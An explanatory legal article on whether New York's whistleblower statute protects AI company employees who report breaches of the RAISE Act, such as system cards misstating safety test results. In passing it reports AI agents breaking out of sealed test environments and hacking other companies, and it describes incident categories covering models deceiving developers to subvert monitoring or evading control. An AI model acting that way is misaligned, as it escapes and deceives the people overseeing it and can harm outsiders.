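# New York Labor Law Section 740 and AI company employees who report safety concerns

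## What are Section 740 and the RAISE Act, and how do they meet?

New York Labor Law Section 740 is the state's general whistleblower statute for private workplaces. It bars employers from punishing workers who report certain violations of law or dangers to the public. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is New York's law on the most powerful AI models and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require companies that build such models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, follow what they have published, and report serious incidents to the state. Neither law mentions the other, but they meet when someone inside an AI company believes the company is breaking the RAISE Act and wants to tell the state.

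A hypothetical tester works in the New York office of a large AI company in February 2027. The company has just released a model with a system card, a document describing what the model can do and how the company tested it. According to the card, the model stayed below the company's danger threshold in a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The tester ran that test and knows that the result came from an earlier version. The company trained the model further before releasing it, and nobody repeated the test on the released version. The tester is considering telling the state's Attorney General.

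Attorney General Letitia James's office invited such reports in a September 2026 alert to AI workers, which the regional news site Fingerlakes1.com covered in *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The alert directs anyone with inside knowledge of unsafe or illegal AI development to a portal on the office's website, where they can complain confidentially and anonymously. Anonymity may not help the tester much, though. If three people ran the test, the company can guess who complained, so the tester has to consider how it might respond.

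### Retaliation and at-will employment

Retaliation means punishing a worker for speaking up, for example by dismissing, demoting, suspending or threatening them. American employment is at will by default, so an employer can dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a law forbids it. Courts in many states let workers sue over dismissals that violate public policy. New York's highest court refused to create such a claim in *Murphy v. American Home Products* in 1983 and left the matter to the legislature, which passed Section 740 the following year. A New York tester whose contract doesn't restrict dismissal therefore needs the protection of a statute and has to meet its terms.

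### Section 740 in outline

The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, the text of Section 740, protects three kinds of act. An employee may disclose an employer's practice, or threaten to disclose it, to a supervisor or a "public body", which includes legislatures, courts, agencies, prosecutors and police. An employee may also give information to a public body investigating the practice, or testify before it. Finally, an employee may object to the practice or refuse to take part in it. The tester could do all three in turn by writing to the Attorney General, answering questions once the office opens an inquiry, and declining to work on the next system card.

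The employee must also reasonably believe that the practice either violates a law, rule or regulation or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Since amendments took effect in January 2022, the employee has not had to prove an actual violation. Section 740 defines "law, rule or regulation" to include any duly enacted state statute and any rule made under one, so the RAISE Act will count from January, as will any rules that the state makes under it.

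Before going to a public body, an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. This rule has five exceptions.

Section 740 does not make any agency responsible for enforcing it. An employee who suffers retaliation has two years to sue the employer, and either side is entitled to a jury trial. The Attorney General might use the tester's report to bring a multimillion-dollar case against the company, but would have no duty under Section 740 to defend the tester's job.

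### Which companies and which risks the RAISE Act covers

The operative text of the RAISE Act is in an amending bill, A. 9449, which the New York State Senate publishes. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

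Most companies that use AI are not frontier developers under the act. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a law firm's analysis, notes that businesses that only use, host or build on other companies' models fall outside the definition. The act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium, and academic research at the state's accredited colleges.

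Many of the duties turn on catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or in causing property damage of over $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
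- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that gives harmful medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would not meet this definition. A collapse in a company's share price would not meet it either, because lost equity value does not count as damage. The act also excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful federal activity, and from harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

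Summaries of the act can misstate its definition of catastrophic risk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, adds to the third item on the list a condition that the evasion demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The bill uses those words in its definition of a critical safety incident. Its definition of catastrophic risk is broader because it has no such condition.

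### What developers must do

| Duty | Who bears it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Review at least yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model |
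| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | At all times |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers | At all times |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours to the DFS office; within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
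| Send the DFS office summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the DFS office's costs | Large frontier developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York; renew every two years |

The DFS office is a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator.

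A frontier AI framework is the document that sets out a company's own safety rules. The act lists ten subjects it must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the dangers of using a model inside the company. The company largely decides what to promise on each subject, but once it publishes a promise, the law obliges it to comply. If the framework in the tester's case commits the company to repeat its biological-weapons test after any substantial further training, skipping the repeat breaks state law. At a rival whose framework contains no such commitment, the same omission might break no law, and an employee there would have to identify another duty the company had breached.

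The system card is probably the company's transparency report, since the act lets developers publish the required information in a system card or model card. Every frontier developer's report must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way for the public to contact the developer. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It may redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must then describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

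The ban on false statements is closest to the tester's worry. It covers anything a frontier developer states about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, so a blog post or a remark to a reporter could violate it, as could a system card. A card that reports an old model's result as a new model's looks false, but whether it is *materially* false would depend on how much the two versions differ. The ban also exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the company has a defense if the card's writers had sensible grounds to treat the versions as equivalent. The tester may not know what the writers believed, even if they know what the test log contains.

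Incident reporting would rarely be the right heading for a complaint about testing. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

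Only the last can occur before anyone is harmed. A model that fails a safety test has usually not caused any of these, and neither has a company that misdescribes the test.

For events that qualify, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Wiley Rein alert notes that California's comparable law, SB 53, allows 15 days. The 24-hour notice goes to the appropriate authority for the emergency, such as the police, and under the alert's interpretation is in addition to the 72-hour report. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the DFS office. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

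The public will see little of this material, because incident reports and the quarterly summaries are exempt from disclosure under the state's freedom of information law. From January 2028, the office will publish a yearly report with the incidents anonymised and aggregated.

### Who enforces it

The Attorney General enforces these duties by civil action. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a false statement that the act forbids, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework.

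The statute applies these penalties only to large frontier developers, although DWT lists them among the provisions that apply to all frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk therefore violates the act but faces no penalty under that section. The penalties are modest for large developers, since $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of the revenue a developer must have to count as large.

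The DFS office collects the filings. It can impose fines only over the disclosure statement. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file one or to correct false information in it, and can recover unpaid assessments. It may share incident reports and risk summaries with other parts of government and must consider sharing them with the Attorney General. It can also make rules to implement the act, including new reporting requirements. California's law gives the agency in charge no such broad power, according to DWT. Section 740 covers rules as well as statutes, so each new duty the office creates would give employees another subject for a protected report.

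Both bodies took shape in the autumn of 2026. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported that the DFS office is called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust) and that its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, would be deputy director. On 17 November James announced her own unit, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), it will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act under Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. The unit is also responsible for chatbot safety, online scams, privacy and intimate-image laws. A report from the tester would probably end up with this unit.

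### From signature to effect

The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that this was a week after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Hochul signed on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite the act. In her memorandum, which DWT quotes, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amending bill, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the first version and replaced it with one much closer to California's law. It also moved the act's starting date from 90 days after it became law to 1 January 2027.

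Preparations since then have kept to that date. A portal for large frontier developers to register opened in November, according to a release from the governor's office, published by SUNY as *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). Companies have until 1 January to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The main threat to the RAISE Act is federal. Trump's executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Spangler. StateScoop overstates the order by describing it as a ban on states enforcing those laws. An executive order does not by itself suspend a state statute, and the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to do that. In November, the leading proposal in Congress to override state AI laws, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft.

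### No retaliation clause

None of the RAISE Act's ten sections, listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), deals with employees. The bill as first proposed did protect them, according to the title of Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, but the final text does not mention retaliation. It also creates no private right of action, so a tester who loses a job over a report cannot sue the company under the RAISE Act, even if the company clearly violated it.

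The act does contain a saving clause, Section 1424, which provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and Section 740 is existing law. If the company fires the tester for writing to the Attorney General, the tester's main recourse under state law is therefore Section 740, a statute written for private employees in general. The tester will have to show that a complaint about a system card fits its terms.

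## What changed in 2022, and how have courts read the statute since?

From 1984 until January 2022, Section 740 protected an employee's report only if the employer had actually broken a law and the violation endangered public health or safety. The tester would have had to prove both points in court after losing the job. Amendments that took effect in January 2022 removed both requirements. Many decisions on the new wording come from the opening stage of a lawsuit, when a judge assumes the employee's account is true.

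New York's Supreme Court is the state's trial court. Appeals go to the Appellate Division, which has four regional departments, and then to the Court of Appeals, the highest court. Federal courts also hear Section 740 claims, for instance when the employer and the employee are citizens of different states.

### Why the 1984 statute protected so few people

In *Murphy v. American Home Prod* (1983), the Court of Appeals left it to the legislature to decide whether to allow wrongful discharge claims. The plaintiff said American Home Products had fired him for telling top management about accounting improprieties. Section 740 as first enacted wouldn't have helped him, because false accounts rarely endanger anyone's health.

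Thomson Reuters' *Retaliatory personnel action by employers; prohibition* (2021) reproduces the statute as it stood just before the change. It covered a practice "in violation of law, rule or regulation" only if the violation created "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". In 2006 the legislature added health care fraud, but no other kind of fraud, as an alternative. The danger also had to affect the public at large, and harm to one person or group was not enough, according to Proskauer's *New York's Whistleblower Protection Law Is Dramatically Expanded* (2021), an analysis by a law firm that defends employers.

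Claire Remba said that the Federation Employment and Guidance Service had dismissed her for objecting to fraudulent billing of New York City and refusing to take part in it. In *Remba v. Federation Employment & Guidance Service* (1990), the Court of Appeals ruled against her, holding that the danger requirement applied to refusals as well as disclosures and that fraudulent billing did not create the required danger. The judges acknowledged that commentators thought the statute too weak, but again left any improvement to the legislature.

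Frank Bordell's position was closer to the tester's. Bordell was a health physicist for General Electric at the Knolls Atomic Power Company. He told his superiors that as many as seven employees might have received enough radiation to require a report to the federal Department of Energy. Their response did not satisfy him, so he went to the department himself. General Electric suspended him three weeks later and fired him eight days after that.

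Bordell conceded that the company had not broken any rule, but argued that a reasonable belief that it had should be enough. In *Bordell v. Gen. Elec. Co.* (1996), the Court of Appeals disagreed and required "proof of an actual violation". It relied partly on a comparison with Civil Service Law Section 75-b, which covers public employees. The legislature had amended that law in 1986 to protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation, but had made no similar change to Section 740.

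The rule was especially hard on technical staff, who often see a warning sign before anyone can establish what it means. In 2015 the Appellate Division dismissed the claim of a PepsiCo researcher who had told supervisors about suspected violations in work on an aroma capsule containing formaldehyde, according to Pospis Law's *Court Dismisses Labor Law § 740 (Whistleblowing) Lawsuit Arising From Termination* (2016).

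In *Webb-Weber*, the Court of Appeals did make it easier to start a case. The chief operating officer of Community Action for Human Services, a non-profit serving people with mental and physical disabilities, said it had dismissed her for complaining to public agencies about its practices. Mintz's *Employees Need Not Identify Specific Law, Rule or Regulation* (2014) reports that the decision overruled several appellate rulings. An employee's court complaint no longer had to name the law the employer had broken, as long as it identified the practice at issue. But the opinion, as excerpted in New York Appellate Digest (2014), repeated that the employee must eventually prove an actual violation and a danger to the public. The amendments have superseded that requirement of proof, though judges still apply the rule about what a complaint must contain.

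Employees whose job was to keep the company within the law had no other claim. Joseph Sullivan, chief compliance officer of the hedge fund business Peconic, said the chief executive fired him days after he objected to "front-running", in this case selling stock before the firm's clients did. In *Sullivan v Harnisch* (2012), the Court of Appeals refused to make an exception to *Murphy* for him.

The New York Court of Appeals had made only one exception to at-will employment, for a lawyer who said that his firm had dismissed him for insisting that it report a colleague's misconduct. The majority distinguished Sullivan because he had four other titles, so compliance was not the core of his job, and because he did not work among fellow members of a self-regulating profession. A full-time AI safety tester could answer the first point but probably not the second. Chief Judge Lippman, dissenting,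 wrote that the ruling would teach compliance officers to "keep their heads down".

For most of the statute's history, an employee who sued under Section 740 gave up other claims over the same treatment, such as breach of contract. Because Section 740 claims were so hard to win, this waiver was a serious deterrent. The legislature repealed it in December 2019, two years before the main reform.

### The old and new texts

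Governor Hochul signed the main reform, Chapter 522 of the Laws of 2021, on 28 October 2021. The table compares the earlier text with the current text, which the New York State Senate publishes.

| | Before 26 January 2022 | Since 26 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered persons | Employees; an employer could defend itself by showing that the worker was an independent contractor | Employees, former employees, and independent contractors who are not themselves employers |
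| Standard of belief | Actual violation | Reasonable belief |
| Subjects of reports | Violations of statutes, ordinances or regulations that endanger public health or safety; health care fraud | Violations of any law, rule or regulation, now including executive orders and rulings of courts and agencies; or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even without a violation |
| Employer notice before a report to a public body | Always necessary, with a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem | Good-faith effort to notify, with the same opportunity; five exceptions |
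| Retaliation | Discharge, suspension, demotion or other adverse action in the terms of employment | Also threats, penalties, harm to a former employee's job prospects, and threats to contact immigration authorities |
| Time limit for suing | One year (two for health care employees suing under a related section) | Two years |
| Jury trial | No right to one | Right for both sides |
| Remedies | Injunction, reinstatement, benefits, lost pay, legal costs | The same, plus front pay instead of reinstatement, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages for willful, malicious or wanton violations |
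| Waiver of other claims | Yes, until 20 December 2019; none after that | None |

The new standard would have changed Bordell's case the most. A court would have asked what a health physicist could reasonably conclude from the exposure data, and his concession that General Electric had broken no rule would not have been enough to defeat his claim. Remba would have needed only a reasonable belief that the billing was illegal.

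As introduced, the Assembly's version of the bill, *An act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* (2021), would have allowed damages for emotional distress and let an employee establish a violation by showing that the report was "a motivating factor" in the retaliation. The enacted text has neither provision, and it keeps the employer's defense that it acted on other grounds. However, the final law covers independent contractors, whom the bill as introduced still excluded.

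### What makes a belief reasonable

Stephen Callahan, a trader, joined HSBC's US rates desk in August 2021. He said he repeatedly warned managers about front-running, the practice Sullivan had objected to a decade earlier, and that he contacted a lawyer at the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission in March 2022. According to his complaint, HSBC denied him a promotion, suspended him, withheld his bonus and, in April 2022, fired him. It then filed a negative termination notice with the securities industry's regulator. In *Callahan v. HSBC Holdings plc* (2024), Judge J. Paul Oetken of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York allowed all of his Section 740 claims to proceed.

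Oetken's test requires that the employee actually believed the conduct was a violation, and that a reasonable person with the same training and experience would have believed it in the same circumstances. HSBC did not appear to dispute that Callahan was sincere. It argued that he had left out facts, such as what the bank had told its customers, that would distinguish illegal front-running from lawful trading. Oetken answered that such facts might show that Callahan was mistaken, but that a mistaken employee can still have a claim. He found it sufficient that Callahan had described specific trades, conversations on the trading desk, a customer's complaint and the bank's history of front-running.

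*Callahan* is weaker authority on Section 740 than it may look. Oetken worked out the test under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law that protects people who report securities fraud, and applied the result to Section 740 with little further discussion. A jury also never weighed Callahan's belief. He and HSBC agreed to end the case in September 2025, each paying their own costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *HSBC Securities, Ex-Trader Agree to End Unlawful Trading Suit* (2025).

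A sincere belief is not enough to satisfy this test, as another Sarbanes-Oxley case shows. A Barclays employee believed that a measure known as MBL was a regulatory requirement and that he was reporting breaches of a federal securities rule. In 2024 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that his belief was not objectively reasonable because MBL was not a legal requirement, according to the law firm Hinshaw's *Implications for New York Employers*. The ruling does not apply in exactly the same way to Section 740, because Sarbanes-Oxley covers only listed kinds of violation and Section 740 covers violations of any law. Still, an employee who reports the breach of a duty that no law imposes would have trouble under either statute, unless the practice also endangers the public.

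State judges have required less from employees at the start of a case. Hamdan Azhar worked at the investment manager BlackRock, which hired an outside firm to build reporting dashboards for its marketing team. He alleged that the firm had neither the best initial score nor the lowest price among the bidders, and that a supervisor involved in the choice was married to one of the firm's managing directors and had not disclosed it. Azhar told another supervisor that he thought this was an illegal conflict of interest and refused to support extending the contract. BlackRock dismissed him a week later, citing a complaint from the contractor about his behavior in a meeting.

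In *Azhar v BlackRock Inc* (2026), Justice Paul Goetz of the New York Supreme Court declined to dismiss the claim about the contract. Given BlackRock's business, he thought it fair to assume that Azhar believed the non-disclosure broke financial laws on self-dealing. Whether any such belief was reasonable was an issue of fact, which BlackRock could contest later. Unlike Oetken, Goetz did not separate the subjective and objective questions. Under his approach, an employee with a plausible story will usually get far enough that the company must hand over documents, but may still lose on the evidence.

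### How precisely an employee must identify the law

Courts have kept the pleading rule from *Webb-Weber*, which now helps employees more because they no longer have to prove a violation later. Goetz applied the rule in a case involving a bank four days before he decided Azhar's case.

Noah Ramos ran operations for Deutsche Bank in the Americas. He alleged that in November 2023 he discovered that poor controls had led the bank's lending business to improperly accrue $173 million, at an eventual loss of $29.5 million. He urged his superiors to report this to regulators. According to Ramos, executives instead told the Federal Reserve that accounting errors were to blame. The bank fired him in March 2024, after a colleague accused him of making an anti-Asian remark. Ramos called that accusation a pretext.

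Deutsche Bank argued that Ramos's complaint described general negligence and identified no law. In *Ramos v Deutsche Bank Sec., Inc* (2026), Goetz agreed that Ramos had cited no specific regulation but held that he did not need to, because his description of the accrual, the failure to report its causes and the alleged lies to investigators gave the bank fair notice. If the bank wanted a list of laws, it could later demand a bill of particulars, a formal statement of the details of a claim. Goetz cited *Gruessner v State*, a 2024 decision in which the Appellate Division's Second Department found a similar complaint sufficient.

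An employee must still give specific facts. Azhar also claimed that BlackRock had punished him for reporting discrimination against Muslim colleagues. Goetz accepted that a report of discrimination against co-workers can support a Section 740 claim, but dismissed this part of the case because Azhar had not said what the discrimination was.

These rulings deal more with what an employee writes in a lawsuit than with what the employee must have said in the original report. BlackRock argued that Azhar's report had mentioned only one of the company's "core principles" and no financial disclosure rule. Goetz let the claim continue by drawing inferences in Azhar's favor, as he had to at that stage. An employee who names a suspected legal violation in the first email would not need those inferences.

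### Reports that are part of the job

Section 740 now applies "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties", a phrase the old text did not contain. The phrase matters for testers because finding problems and telling a manager about them is their ordinary work, and an employer might argue that such a report is not whistleblowing.

The phrase is awkwardly placed in the enacted text. It directly follows the words about retaliation against an employee, so it could be read literally as describing the employer's action. In the Assembly bill as introduced, it followed the words about what the employee does, which makes clear that a report was meant to count even if making it was the employee's job.

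*Ramos* is consistent with this reading. Ramos was in charge of the operations whose failures he reported, and his claim over his firing survived. But Deutsche Bank does not seem to have argued that his duties disqualified him, so Goetz did not need to interpret the phrase. An employer could still make that argument in a later case, though it would probably lose given the wording.

### Breaches of internal policy

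Breaking a company's own rules does not violate a "law, rule or regulation". The Appellate Division's First Department, which covers Manhattan and the Bronx, held in *Clendenin v VOA of America–Greater New York* in 2023 that an alleged breach of an employee handbook could not support a claim. Goetz followed *Clendenin* in *Azhar*. The BlackRock claim survived only because the undisclosed marriage could plausibly breach financial law as well as company principles.

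This limit matters at AI companies, where many safety commitments began as voluntary policies. The RAISE Act's duty to follow a published framework will not cover internal testing rules outside that framework, so an employee who reports a breach of those rules will need to point to another law or a danger to the public.

### Where the courts disagree

Judges have disagreed most openly about whether the amendments apply to events before 26 January 2022. Michael Spiegel, a front desk agent at a Manhattan hotel, complained that windows lacked safety bars, flammable materials blocked a fire exit and construction work had no permits. The hotel later fired him. The trial court rejected his claim, which would have been correct under the old law because he had not proved a violation.

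The First Department reversed in *Spiegel v 226 Realty LLC* (2024). It held that the amendment was remedial, meaning it corrected a defect in existing law, and should apply to earlier events. According to the court, the legislature had wanted to close the gap between Section 740 and the law for public employees, which had defeated Bordell. The ruling revived Spiegel's claim even though an arbitrator had found that the hotel had just cause to fire him after a hostile altercation with its owner. Oetken had already reached the same conclusion about retroactivity in *Callahan*, where the denied promotion came a month before the amendments took effect.

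Five months after *Spiegel*, Judge Lewis Liman of the federal court in Manhattan declined to follow it in *Accettola v. He*. An employee had reported concerns about her employer's pandemic relief loans. Liman applied the statute's old text, under which her claim failed because the loans posed no risk to public health or safety. As *A Look Back on the Retroactivity of New York's Amended Whistleblower Protection* (Trafimow and Nemon, 2025) explains at length, he reasoned that nearly every amendment fixes some defect, so calling one remedial proves little about whether it is retroactive. He added that applying the amendment retroactively would not encourage anyone to speak up, since the people it would help had already done so without expecting protection.

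Liman's argument about incentives is stronger. *Spiegel*, however, binds trial courts in Manhattan unless a higher court overrules it. It displaced *Pisano v. Reynolds*, a 2023 trial court decision against retroactivity that Pospis Law's *NY Labor Law § 740 Not Applied Retroactively* (2023) describes. Oddly, the First Department supported its own conclusion by quoting *Pisano*'s remark that the amendment only lessens a plaintiff's burden.

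The dispute now matters only in lawsuits already under way because, as Trafimow and Nemon point out, even the longer two-year limit has run out for retaliation before January 2022. Any court will apply the new text to an employee who reports a violation of the RAISE Act.

*Callahan* and *Ramos* also conflict over Form U5, the notice securities firms must file when a registered employee leaves. A negative notice can end a career. In *Callahan*, Oetken treated HSBC's negative notice as retaliation that could support a Section 740 claim. Goetz dismissed Ramos's separate claim over his notice, reasoning that the notice was inseparable from the firing itself. AI companies file no such form, but the same question could come up if one gave a former tester a damaging reference soon after firing them.

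### No decision yet about AI

None of these cases involves an AI developer or a report about the safety of an AI system. The case with the most similar employer is *Ophir v. Koneksa Health*, in which a Manhattan trial court in May 2026 allowed a claim against a digital health company to proceed. Pospis Law's *NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim Based on Termination Following Complaint* (2026) describes the employee's report as a complaint about someone spiking a female employee's drink, which was unrelated to the company's technology.

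The recent cases come mostly from finance, where staff can compare what they see with detailed rules that regulators have enforced for decades. The RAISE Act has no such history. A company could argue that an employee had no basis for their reading of an untested law, but the employee could reply that several readings are reasonable when none is settled. *Bordell*, a case about a specialist's reading of safety data, is still the closest precedent on the facts, but the Court of Appeals decided it under a standard that no longer applies.

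## Which safety concerns at an AI company are protected?

An AI company employee's report can rest on either of Section 740's two grounds, a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to the public. From January 2027, the first ground will be stronger for most of these employees because they will be able to cite the RAISE Act. But the act doesn't require any particular test. An employee who thinks the company's tests are too weak, but can find no false statement or broken commitment by the company, may have only the danger ground. It is unclear how a New York court would apply that ground to a catastrophe that may never happen.

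### The company's conduct and the model's behavior

On both grounds, the report must concern an "activity, policy or practice of the employer", according to the New York State Senate's published text. Suppose a tester finds that a model will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. That finding alone describes the model rather than the company's conduct. If managers saw the finding and released the model anyway, or left the finding out of the system card, the tester can report that conduct.

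This distinction matters more now that models act with little supervision. In several cases before September 2026, developers' AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies, according to Spangler. If an employee reported such an incident by describing only the agent's actions, the company could argue that the report wasn't about its own conduct. That argument would be fairly weak, because running an agent in a poorly sealed environment is an activity of the company, and "activity" seems broad enough to cover a single occasion. Still, the employee can avoid the argument by recording who at the company knew about the behavior, when they knew, and what they did next.

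The same applies to mistakes by outsiders. If an independent laboratory makes a mistake in an evaluation, that mistake is not the developer's practice, but publishing the result after the developer learns of the mistake is the developer's practice.

### RAISE Act violations an employee might notice

Technical staff can often spot false statements about test results by comparing a system card with the test log. The ban also covers misleading statements, so a card could violate it even if every sentence were true. For example, a card might report that a model failed nine of ten attempts to plan a dangerous experiment, but leave out that the testers had switched off the search tools that customers would have.

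The act penalizes large frontier developers for false statements about catastrophic risk, although the law firm Davis Polk writes that it provides no enforcement against such statements. In the bill published by the New York State Senate, the penalty section covers any statement that violates "subdivision four", which contains both of the act's bans on false statements. The act provides no enforcement against false statements by smaller frontier developers, but their employees can still use Section 740, which applies whether or not anyone could fine the company for the violation.

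The exception to the ban requires both good faith and reasonableness. A writer who believed a claim but had no reasonable basis for it would not qualify, nor would one who knew that a plausible claim was false.

An employee often sees the test results but not how the card's writers discussed them. A statement within the exception doesn't violate the law, so a company could argue that nobody outside that discussion can reasonably believe the law was broken. That argument would probably fail, because Judge Oetken rejected a similar one from HSBC in *Callahan*.

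The answer may be different if the employee already knows the company's explanation. A tester who has read a careful memo on why two versions of a model should score alike needs some reason to think the memo is wrong. But if a tester has warned the writers of a company statement about an error in it, and the company later repeats the claim, the tester has good reason to doubt their good faith. The warning is weaker evidence of bad faith in the original statement, because the writers may have made it honestly.

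Departures from a frontier AI framework can be easier to judge than misleading statements, because the employee only has to compare the published document with what happened. This is easier when the wording is specific. An employee can check whether a company kept the commitment "we will test every model before release," but "we test models as appropriate" leaves the company nearly all of its discretion.

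A company could also argue that it changed the framework before it skipped the step. The act gives a company 30 days to publish a material change but does not make clear whether the company may follow the new version before publishing it. Either way, an employee who relied on the published version would probably have a reasonable belief, unless they had heard about the change.

Unreported incidents are harder to identify. An employee has to believe both that the event was one of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident and that the company missed its deadline. The reports are confidential, so many employees won't know whether the company filed one. The DFS office may let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard instead. A company that does so must send the office a copy of each report. Davis Polk notes that no such federal standard exists yet.

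Summaries can be missing from a large developer's transparency report or from its filings with the DFS office. An employee who knows the company ran an assessment under its framework can check whether the transparency report mentions it, though the company may have lawfully redacted some details.

The filings have to cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models. If the company never made such an assessment, it can argue that it had nothing to send. The better complaint might be that it violated its framework, which must describe how it assesses and manages these risks. The company may also have agreed with the office on a schedule other than the usual three months. An employee who didn't know this could still reasonably believe that a filing was late, even if it wasn't.

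None of these violations has to endanger anyone, so an employee who reports a missing summary needs no evidence that the model is dangerous.

### Weak tests that break no commitment

The largest gap is in the quality of the tests. The RAISE Act requires a large developer to describe in detail how it sets danger thresholds and assesses its models against them. It doesn't specify how many attempts a model should get at a dangerous task, how skilled the testers should be, or what score should rule out release.

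Suppose a company promises in its framework to "evaluate biological risk before deployment". It gives the model 40 multiple-choice questions about virology, and the system card accurately describes the test and its result. A biologist on the staff thinks the test is nearly worthless, because answering such questions is very different from helping someone through months of laboratory work. The biologist may well be right, but the company has published a framework, followed it and told the truth about what it did.

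The biologist could argue that the framework leaves out required details. A framework that states only "we evaluate biological risk" might not describe the company's methods "in detail", and the act allows a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If those standards called for more demanding tests, a framework that didn't mention them would look incomplete. But a company could comply by disclosing that it follows only some of the standards.

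An employee might do better to challenge the card's conclusion than the test. The company's statement could be misleading if it says the evaluation shows the model "cannot meaningfully assist" an attacker after its own specialists have told it that the test cannot show this. A company that reported the score and admitted the test's limits would be much safer.

Rules from the DFS office could narrow the gap, though probably not close it. The office could perhaps require companies to publish more about their methods, and a company that didn't would then violate a rule that counts under Section 740. A rule prescribing the tests themselves would be easier to challenge, because the act imposes no duty to test.

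In the findings at the start of the bill, the legislature says that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". An employee could quote this to explain why a weak test matters, but a finding imposes no duty that a company could violate. Without a violation, the biologist has to show a reasonable belief that the public was in danger.

### Whether a possible catastrophe is a "specific" danger

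Cases on Section 740's danger requirement, such as *Remba* and *Accettola*, have mostly been about money. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon obviously concerns public health, so these cases don't settle much for AI employees. The harder questions are how likely the harm must be and how specifically the employee must be able to describe it.

Federal courts have dealt with these questions because the whistleblower law for federal employees uses almost the same phrase. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit treated the likelihood and imminence of harm as relevant to whether a danger was specific, and the severity of harm as relevant to whether it was substantial. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions would not qualify. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, had spoken publicly about a shortage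 of officers, and in 2010 the court held that she had made protected disclosures. One of her warnings was about a parkway where patrols had fallen and accidents had risen.

New York judges don't have to follow *Chambers*, but a company would cite it. The size of a possible catastrophe helps an employee show that the danger is substantial. Under *Chambers*, it would not show that the danger is specific, which employees of AI companies will find difficult to prove.

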